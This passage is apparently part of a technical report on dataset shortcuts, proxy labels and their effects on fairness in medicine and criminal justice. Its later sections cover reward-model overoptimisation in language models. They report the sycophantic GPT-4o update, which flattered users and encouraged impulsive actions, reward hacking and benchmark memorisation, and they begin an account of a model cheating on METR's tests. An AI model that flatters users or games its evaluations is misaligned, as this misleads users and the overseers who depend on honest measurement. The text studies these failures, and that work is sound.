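With C = 0, the camera angle determines the object, so a robot can ignore its instructions and still do everything right in training. With C = 12, specifying the object takes 4 bits, and the angle still provides 1 of them. More variety within each dataset therefore leaves the shortcut in place but makes it less sufficient, because the model has to get the other 3 bits from the instruction or the scene.

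Removing the shortcut requires the datasets to overlap. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on the normalised mutual information that falls to zero if the two datasets contain all the same objects and angles, but their proof works only if each shared value is also equally common in both. Suppose hospitals A and B from the example both have type 1 and type 2 scanners, but A takes 90% of its images with type 1 and B takes 90% with type 2, whatever the diagnosis. Every diagnosis and scanner type occurs at both hospitals, yet 73% of the merged images from type 1 scanners show the disease, compared with 17% of those from type 2.

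Robots took the shortcut in simulated tests. Xing and colleagues instructed three models trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its datasets. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of coke, a task from another dataset. The researchers suspect that models follow the pictures instead of the instructions because the datasets differ more in appearance than in wording, and larger differences have more influence early in training.

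They examined the causes in a simulation where a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. In training, one set of bowl positions always came with one range of camera angles, and another set with another range. In the test, they swapped the ranges. When the datasets had little variety within them and were far apart, the models failed completely and tended to reach for the position that had gone with the camera angle in training. The models sometimes succeeded when the range of angles within each dataset was wider or the ranges were closer together. More bowl positions also helped the two models that received instructions in words, but not the one that worked from images alone.

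Adding variety can also make a model perform worse. Xing and colleagues raised the number of angles from two to ten but gave every task its own angle, in effect splitting the data into ten datasets with nothing in common, and one model's success rate dropped to zero.

They then repeated the experiment with a real arm and π0, a model already trained extensively on robot data. They trained it further on 20 demonstrations with one object, filmed from the left, and 20 with another object, filmed from the right. For the test, they swapped the camera positions. Human judges scored each attempt for reliance on the shortcut, from 0 for none to 1 for a clear case.

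| Additional training data | Shortcut score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 20 |
| Demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides | 0 | 75 |
| Artificial views of each scene from the other side | 0.15 | 55 |

The third object links the two camera angles because it appears with both. The experiment used only ten attempts per condition, and some of the improvement may come from having more demonstrations. Swapping objects between images with editing software also reduced the shortcut, both in simulation and on the real arm. Xing and colleagues have not tried these remedies on the full collection, where generating new images would be expensive and could introduce new artefacts.

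### Choosing and weighting sources

Merging helped in most of Compton and colleagues' comparisons, so refusing all outside data would be a poor policy, but developers need a way to predict which sources will help. Shen and colleagues studied American intensive-care records and found both gains and losses from adding hospitals. They approached the problem of prediction by measuring how much the training data differ from the data the model will receive in use.

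Let δ be such a distance, from a family of measures that includes the widely used Kullback-Leibler divergence. Merging can bring data closer to the target than any of the sources are. One hospital may have too many old patients and another too many young ones, for instance, while the two together have about the right mix. Let c be the amount by which the merged data are closer than the average source, n the number of records after merging and n_k the number in the new source. Shen and colleagues prove that adding the source can't reduce the distance if

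δ(new source) − c × n / n_k ≥ δ(merged data).

If c is zero, this means that a source farther from the target than the existing data moves the mixture away from the target. The greater distance raises a theoretical upper limit on the error, but the lemma does not show whether the extra records make up for it.

Shen and colleagues used dataset classification to estimate the distance. They trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and averaged its scores on the records of the hospital they might add. The average is near 0.5 when the hospitals are hard to distinguish and near 1 when they are easy to distinguish.

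The researchers tested this on 12 hospitals, using 1,500 patients from each to train models that predict which patients will die. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. Adding one hospital's data could raise the AUC by 0.08 or lower it by 0.01, depending on the pair of hospitals. Across all pairs, the classifier's score had a correlation of −0.30 with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at the other. That accounts for only about 9% of the variation, but differences in the patients' age, sex and race, or in death rates, had no significant correlation with how well the model worked.

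A model trained on hospital 199's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, adding data from the three most distant ones lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals left it unchanged. The type of model matters too. For another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even when data from the three most distant sources were added.

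Again, a better average did not mean a better result for everyone. With the three closest hospitals added, accuracy for the worst-off group of patients fell from 75% to 50% at hospital 199 and rose from 58% to 83% at hospital 443. The groups were small, so chance may account for much of both changes. But a developer who selects sources by AUC alone would miss such a fall.

Developers can also keep all the records and give them different weights. To make source and label independent, each record gets the weight

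w = P(Y = y) · P(D = d) / P(Y = y, D = d).

In the example with 2,000 images, weighting counts each of A's healthy patients 2.75 times and each of B's diseased patients 4.5 times, while patients in the other two groups count about 0.6 times each. The disease then has a weighted share of 45% at both hospitals, and no image is discarded. The drawback is that B's 100 images of diseased patients now count as 450, so any peculiarity they share has more influence on the model. Compton and colleagues did not test weighting, but they cite research in which it performed about as well as removing images.

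Weighting whole sources, a different technique, changes which source dominates the training but does not remove the correlation. If all of B's images count double, 80% of A's patients and 10% of B's are still diseased. Re-Mix, which Hejna and colleagues proposed for robot data in 2024, learns such weights automatically. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, which generally gives more weight to the sources on which a model is doing worst. Xing and colleagues report that Re-Mix improved results on Open X-Embodiment by reducing the share of some fragmented datasets and increasing that of more cohesive ones.

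Some developers have largely stopped using the collection. According to Xing and colleagues, the teams behind two 2025 robot models, π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics, rely mostly on data gathered under controlled conditions, holding some factors fixed and varying others systematically. Xing and colleagues see these models' success as support for their theory, though the models also differ from earlier ones in other ways. Few hospitals could collect data this way, because they can't choose which patients fall ill.

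## When a measurable outcome replaces the one that matters

Choosing and weighting sources does not help if they all contain the wrong quantity. For example, a hospital may have years of accurate bills but no measure of its patients' need for care. If a developer trains a model to predict the bills, the bills are a *proxy label*, Y in place of Y*, and tests on held-back data cannot show how well the model predicts need. Developers of language models do something similar when they train on users' ratings.

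### When a proxy label does little harm

A proxy label does little harm to a ranking if two conditions hold:

- Among cases with the same Y*, the label does not depend on the inputs X.
- The average label rises with Y*.

For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the case from the first section in which doctors' errors are equally common for every kind of patient, so the model still ranks patients correctly. With enough data, a hospital with 100 places would pick the same 100 people as it would using a model trained on the true outcomes, even if the label records only 30% of real cases. A label that is right 95% of the time can do more harm if most of its errors concern people from one town.

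For amounts, the two conditions are not quite enough. Suppose patient A will certainly have four chronic conditions, while patient B has an even chance of none or seven. A has more chronic conditions on average (4 against 3.5). But if four cost $4,000 and seven cost $10,000, B has the higher expected cost ($5,000) and ranks first by cost.

An error that depends on X is more serious. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 a year per chronic condition on one group of patients, and $700 on equally ill patients in a second group, who find it harder to get appointments. A programme of extra care admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $3,500. Patients in the first group qualify with four conditions ($4,000). Patients in the second group need five, because four cost only $2,800.

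This happens only if the inputs contain information about the group. If the only input is the number of conditions, and both groups have the same number of patients at each count, the model predicts $850 per condition for everybody, and both groups qualify at five conditions. Once the inputs include last year's spending or the patient's postcode, the model can partly distinguish the groups. Its cost predictions improve and the unequal thresholds return, even if the group itself is not an input.

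*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several datasets. Biased labels led to the most unfairness in datasets whose inputs contained strong clues to a person's group. Even when label bias was fairly weak, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data could serve that group better than including it.

### Cost as a label for health need

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely examine them, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the inputs, label and scores of one widely used algorithm, along with data on the patients' later health. Its main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539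 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

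The reason was that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Comparing average costs alone would have hidden this, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540). They were also much sicker, averaging 1.9 conditions compared with 1.2.

To express the gap as a number of places, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm had to predict, so a retrained model could not be expected to reach 46.5%.

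In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of changing the label by training three models in the same way, each on a different label. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used for training | Share of all costs (%) | Share of avoidable costs (%) | Share of active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
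|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. This group accounted for less of the total cost than the group selected with the original label, but almost as much of the avoidable cost, which such programmes mainly try to prevent.

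The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method.

Doctors' judgement had corrected little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

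The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the count, like cost, probably understates need among people with poor access to care. Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme, an assumption Obermeyer and colleagues accepted without testing.

### Arrests in place of offences

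Many American courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant. Courts usually want to know whether the person will commit another crime, but the label in the training data is whether the police arrest them again. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined how often an offence leads to an arrest. They used about 3.5 million violent incidents that police agencies in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

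| Offence | White offenders arrested (%) | Black offenders arrested (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73 | 67 |
| Rape | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |
| All five | 56 | 42 |

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for every type of crime, the opposite of what many critics of arrest data expect. The evidence on drug offences suggests the reverse. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. A single correction by race therefore could not suit both kinds of crime.

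Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders for violent crime comes from where the offences took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each place the rates for Black and White offenders were similar, but when the two places are pooled, the rate for Black offenders is 15 percentage points lower. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may help them less. Differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute.

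A model trained on arrests would learn these differences. If two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing one assault that the police hear about, their chances of a new arrest are about 10% and 22% at those cities' rates. A person likely to commit rape would also get a lower score than one equally likely to commit aggravated assault, because reported rapes lead to an arrest far less often.

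The size of the error cannot be read off the arrest data. If nobody is wrongly arrested, the data show only the product

P(arrest | X = x) = s(x) · p(x),

where p(x) is now the probability of an offence and s(x) the probability that an offence leads to arrest. An arrest rate of 12% fits an offending rate of 24% with half the offences leading to arrest, and it fits an offending rate of 48% with a quarter leading to arrest equally well. More arrest records will only measure the 12% more precisely.

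The FBI's incident data supply part of s(x), but they leave out crimes the police never heard about. According to a national survey of victims, people reported only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019. The incident data also lack offender identifiers, so researchers can't tell how many offences one person committed. That matters because a small group of people commit more than 100 crimes a year, each with a low chance of arrest. Regression did not settle the question of race either, because the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size and sometimes in sign when Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues varied the mix of incidents. Progress requires some cases in which researchers have measured offending another way, such as confidential interviews.

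Developers often respond to a weak model by adding inputs. If the model is trained on a proxy label, this can worsen its predictions of the true outcome. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that developers should exclude an input if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. The paper's example is a defendant's neighbourhood.

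The signs can differ, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose that in each of two areas, half the people commit one offence a year and half commit four. Each offence has a 40% chance of leading to arrest in the heavily policed area and a 10% chance in the other.

| Among people arrested last year | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Commit four offences a year | 69% | 77% |
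| Will be arrested this year | 72% | 29% |

An arrest is stronger evidence of frequent offending where arrests are rare. But a model that is given the area will score people from the heavily policed area much higher. Without the area, it would give people from every area the same score, which is closer to the truth about their offending.

### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

Arrest records are also incomplete because a court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Banks likewise learn about repayment only from people they lend to, and universities learn about grades only from students they admit. Researchers call outcomes that are observed only after certain decisions *selective labels*.

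In the notation of the first section, R = 1 now means that the judge released the defendant. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Fifty come to the hearing with relatives who promise to look after them, but the files don't record this, and 10% of these defendants would reoffend. The other 50 come alone, and 40% of them would reoffend. The judge releases 45 of the first group and 10 of the second. On average, 8.5 of these 55 reoffend, so a model trained on these 55 learns a risk of about 15% for anyone with such a file. If the court relied on the model and released all 100, 25% would reoffend.

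This is the same kind of selection as a doctor's decision to order an X-ray, but it is harder to correct. A researcher can X-ray every patient in a study, as Van Vugt and colleagues did, but nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the more lenient judges' records show what happens to some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, but not what would happen to defendants whom every judge detains.

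Some developers avoid the gap by using the earlier decision as the label, since every applicant received one. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, notes that St George's Medical School used past admissions decisions this way. The resulting algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities, and the school withdrew it.

### Early results in place of final ones

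Sometimes the outcome that matters is observable but takes too long to appear. A trial of a heart drug may need years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers may measure something that changes within weeks, such as an irregular heartbeat. This early measure is called a *surrogate outcome*.

A surrogate has to do more than predict the final outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter requirement, which people now call the Prentice criterion. With T for the treatment and S for the surrogate, its central condition is

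P(Y* | S, T) = P(Y* | S).

The treatment must affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must be related to the final outcome. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must provide no further information about that outcome.

A drug can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient. Suppose that without the drug, half the patients have an irregular heartbeat. Of these, 10% die within a year, compared with 4% of the others, so overall mortality is 7%. The drug reduces the share with an irregular heartbeat to 20%. If it affected mortality only by changing heartbeats, mortality would fall to 5.2% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4%). But suppose the drug also has a toxic effect that adds three percentage points to everyone's risk of death. Mortality then rises to 8.2%. An irregular heartbeat still predicts death both with and without the drug, so this correlation doesn't reveal the harm. Similarly, in a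 large American trial around 1990, two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats led to more deaths than a placebo.

Researchers can check the criterion only in studies that also measured the final outcome. A surrogate that worked for older drugs may fail for a new one with different side effects.

Economists have developed a *surrogate index*, which combines several early outcomes. Researchers first take past data with both early and final outcomes and fit a model of the expected final outcome, h(s) = E[Y* | S = s], where s is now the whole list of early outcomes. They then apply it to a new experiment:

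estimated effect = average h(S) with treatment − average h(S) without.

Suppose that in past records, fifth-year earnings averaged $30,000 for people who had a job at both six and twelve months, $22,000 for those who had one at only one of these times, and $12,000 for the rest. A training course raises the share of people in the first group from 30% to 40%, leaves the second at 30%, and lowers the third from 40% to 30%. Expected fifth-year earnings rise from $20,400 to $22,200, so the estimated effect is $1,800.

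This estimate, which nobody can be sure of before the fifth year, needs two assumptions. The early outcomes together must capture the whole effect of the course on later earnings, and the relation between early and late outcomes must be the same in the new experiment as in the past data. Adding wages or job type to the index makes the first assumption more plausible. But if the course mostly places people in temporary jobs that end after a year, and the index omits job type, $1,800 will be too high.

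The accuracy of a prediction can be a poor measure of its benefit, because even an accurate list of pupils at risk helps only if the school can do something useful for them. Liu and colleagues report that a six-year randomised trial of a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out suggested that it had little or no effect on their success.

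### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

When Y* is unobservable, one can at least check that a score does not mainly predict something else. A questionnaire for depression should identify depression better than it identifies anxiety. Psychologists call this *discriminant validity*, and Coston turned it into a statistical test for prediction models. The user picks one or more acceptable proxies for the target and an "impermissible" outcome, such as race or another disease. The test then has three steps:

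1. For each outcome separately, fit a curve that converts the score into a probability of that outcome, using data set aside for this purpose.
2. For each person in the test data, calculate the loss for every outcome.
3. Test whether the losses for the impermissible outcome are reliably higher than those for the acceptable proxies.

A model passes only if there is strong evidence that it predicts the acceptable outcomes better. A failure is inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small.

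Coston tried this test on a model that predicts whether law students' first-year grades are above the median from their entrance test scores and undergraduate grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender. It failed for race, because race had a lower loss than all three acceptable outcomes for 91% of students.

This result may have a lot to do with the fact that 93% of students in the data are White. After the first step, a score with no information about race would give every student a 93% probability of being White. The logarithmic loss would then be only 0.07 for each White student (−log 0.93), compared with 0.69 for a coin-toss prediction of above-median grades, so race would seem easier to predict than grades for most students, whatever the score contained. Coston included the calibration step to keep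 differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but it can't remove this advantage. A version of the model trained to conceal race also failed, although its correlation with race was only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the original.

The AUC gives better evidence of a problem because it does not depend on how common each group is. The original model had an AUC of 0.89 for race and 0.63 for the first-year grades it was trained to predict. A fairer version of the test might compare how much the score improves on guessing the base rate for each outcome.

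The second application was COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used. Coston tested whether the score predicts rearrest within two years better than it predicts being under 25 or being Black. Neither test established this, though the one for race narrowly missed the threshold (a p-value of 0.0255 against 0.025). The AUCs were 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

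Coston stresses that passing would not have shown that rearrest is a good measure of crime. A comparison with race might not expose a harmful proxy either. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black and White patients had similar average scores, at the 52nd and 50th percentiles, yet the score understated Black patients' needs.

### What a proxy can still show

Often no better label exists, and the alternative to a flawed score is an official's habit or a rule of thumb that is also flawed. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a model with what the organisation would do without it. Such comparisons can be valid even if the proxy's absolute values are wrong.

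If the harmlessness condition holds, one can compare two models by their accuracy on the proxy. Let u be the share of true cases among those with the label 1, and v the share among those with the label 0. Then

AUC on Y − ½ = (u − v) × (AUC on Y* − ½).

For Van Vugt's patients, u is 0.57 (41 of 72) and v is 0.04 (99 of 2,738). Measured against the doctors' diagnoses, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 would score about 0.66, and one with 0.75 about 0.63. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first. The formula fails if one model uses an input that predicts the errors in the labels, as neighbourhood does when arrests are used to measure crime.

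Comparisons over time can also remain valid. If the share of assaults that lead to an arrest stays constant in a city, a 10% rise in arrests there means a 10% rise in assaults, even if nobody knows the share. This reasoning does not justify comparing Memphis with Nashville, because the share could differ between the two cities.

One can still set limits without assuming which reoffenders escape arrest. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova assume only that nobody is wrongly arrested and that a given number of reoffenders go undetected. Suppose the police rearrest 400 of 1,000 released defendants, and a risk tool had flagged 200 of these 400 and 120 of the other 600. Suppose also that 100 of those 600 reoffended without being caught.

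| | Measured with rearrests | If the tool flagged all 100 | If it flagged none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders whom the tool missed | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Others whom it wrongly flagged | 20% | 4% | 24% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 62.5% | 94% | 62.5% |

The last row can only improve, so the measured figure is a safe minimum. The other two can move in either direction.

This bears on a long dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than White ones. Some of its defenders replied that such a gap follows from different rates of reoffending. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova supposed that enough White reoffenders had escaped arrest to make the true rates equal. The gaps in error rates then grew larger than the measured gaps for most ways of dividing these hidden reoffenders between flagged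 and unflagged defendants. To keep the mathematics simple, their main analysis treats the arrest records of Black defendants as complete. The later figures on violent crime suggest that more offences by Black offenders may go without an arrest. If so, the calculation would need to include hidden reoffenders in both groups.

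## When ratings and automated tests replace the judgement they stand for

The models in the previous section only predict a proxy, so a rare mistake in the labels usually does little damage. Developers of language models *optimise* against a proxy. The model writes answers, and a program scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a rare kind of answer scores far too high, training makes it common.

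Suppose an automatic judge is right about 99.9% of a random sample of answers, but the one answer in 1,000 that it gets wrong is worthless and receives its top score. If a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a worthless answer is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.1% for one answer, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

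### Preference data and reward models

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect *preference data*. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* to predict these choices. It gives each answer a number r, and in the usual version

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

If answer a scores two points more than answer b, the predicted chance that a person prefers a is 88%.

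The reward model can then stand in for people in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement learning* makes many small changes to the language model itself so that its answers score higher. With either method, the score is two steps removed from what the developers want, because the reward model approximates the raters' choices, which in turn approximate the quality of the answers.

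*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of an error in the first step, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contain apologies. This may matter little when the reward model compares ordinary answers, because few of them contain apologies. But training a language model against these scores encourages it to apologise in every answer, even when no apology is needed.

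### How far optimisation helps

To study this effect, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against a small reward model and tracked the score from the large one, which they treated as the true reward.

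They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of

log(probability under the optimised model / probability under the starting model).

For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, and α and β as constants that depend on the reward model, the following formulas fitted the true reward:

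| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, relative to the start | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Back to the starting level at d = | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The first peak is where the derivative, α − 2βd, equals zero. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per question. The gain would disappear at d = 4, which would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can go further with less computation, because each step starts where the last one ended.

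Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the harm from overoptimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A penalty on divergence, a common safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

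Random errors in the scores do not explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the score is the true quality X plus unrelated noise Z, both normally distributed. Then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, quality still improves as the score rises, by one point for every two points of score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the preference data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

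These experiments used small models from 2022. The "true" reward was also a model's output, so the experiments could not measure any gap between what raters choose and what is good for them.

### What later work found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements serving as the true reward, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that overoptimisation persists across training methods.

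Some imperfect proxies don't produce this curve. If a reward model scores every answer five points too high, it still ranks the answers correctly, so optimisation does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar example. It cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve.

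*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a model trained to answer legal questions became less accurate early in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy score rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The divergence was still below 0.01, so a limit suited to Gao and colleagues' models would not have prevented the damage. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

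How much optimisation a reward model can support depends on how much preference data it has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain in true reward can grow no faster than roughly

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the largest divergence allowed. A thousand comparisons have a logarithm of 6.9 and a million have one of 13.8, so a thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The useful amount of divergence also grows only with the logarithm of M.

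Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge in place of people, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable reward, while M itself explained 57.1%. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula.

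In the formula, the ceiling levels off but never falls. In the proof, the reward model gives each answer its expected true reward given the data, and optimising against these scores never does harm on average. The fall in real experiments must therefore come from reward models that extrapolate badly. Developers also can't locate the peak from the proxy score. Aouad and colleagues used the large judge to find it, but developers without a judge they trust would need new human ratings.

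### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the signals it used to train an update of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and in some cases the memory feature made sycophancy worse. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

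Changing the weights on the main signal and user ratings can reverse which answer training rewards. This can happen when a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer wins as soon as user ratings count for more than 40%. Neither signal has become less accurate.

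Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, asked experts to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions. The evaluation results were generally good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the model, but the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to revealing that these ratings rewarded the wrong thing. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI put more weight on the positive test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

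The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

One way to look for such problems is to test the new reward signal before training on it. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) proposes scoring a sample of the current model's answers with both the old and the edited reward model. The score differences indicate which behaviours training will strengthen. This method could easily miss a behaviour that is still rare in the sample.

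### Tests in place of a reviewer

For computer code, developers can run automated tests instead of asking people to judge the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code to fix it. It passes if the new code satisfies tests that were hidden from the model. The tests stand in for an experienced programmer who would read the code and decide whether it solves the problem.

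OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was tests that accepted only one particular solution. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct code with another name failed. Other tests checked for features missing from the description.

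Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved fairly, a model could fairly score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, a higher score may show only that a model has seen the answers. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description.

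OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be.

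These flaws distort scores in both directions. Some tests reject correct code, but others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The leading model passed 587 of the public tasks (80.3%). The engineers had found fault with all but 482, so it must have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of the full set, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This roughly agrees with OpenAI's figures. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and excluding these lowers the share of tasks they found faulty from 34.1% to 24.7%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied existing solutions.

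### When a model breaks the rules of the test

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how the research organisation METR measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks and calculates its *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

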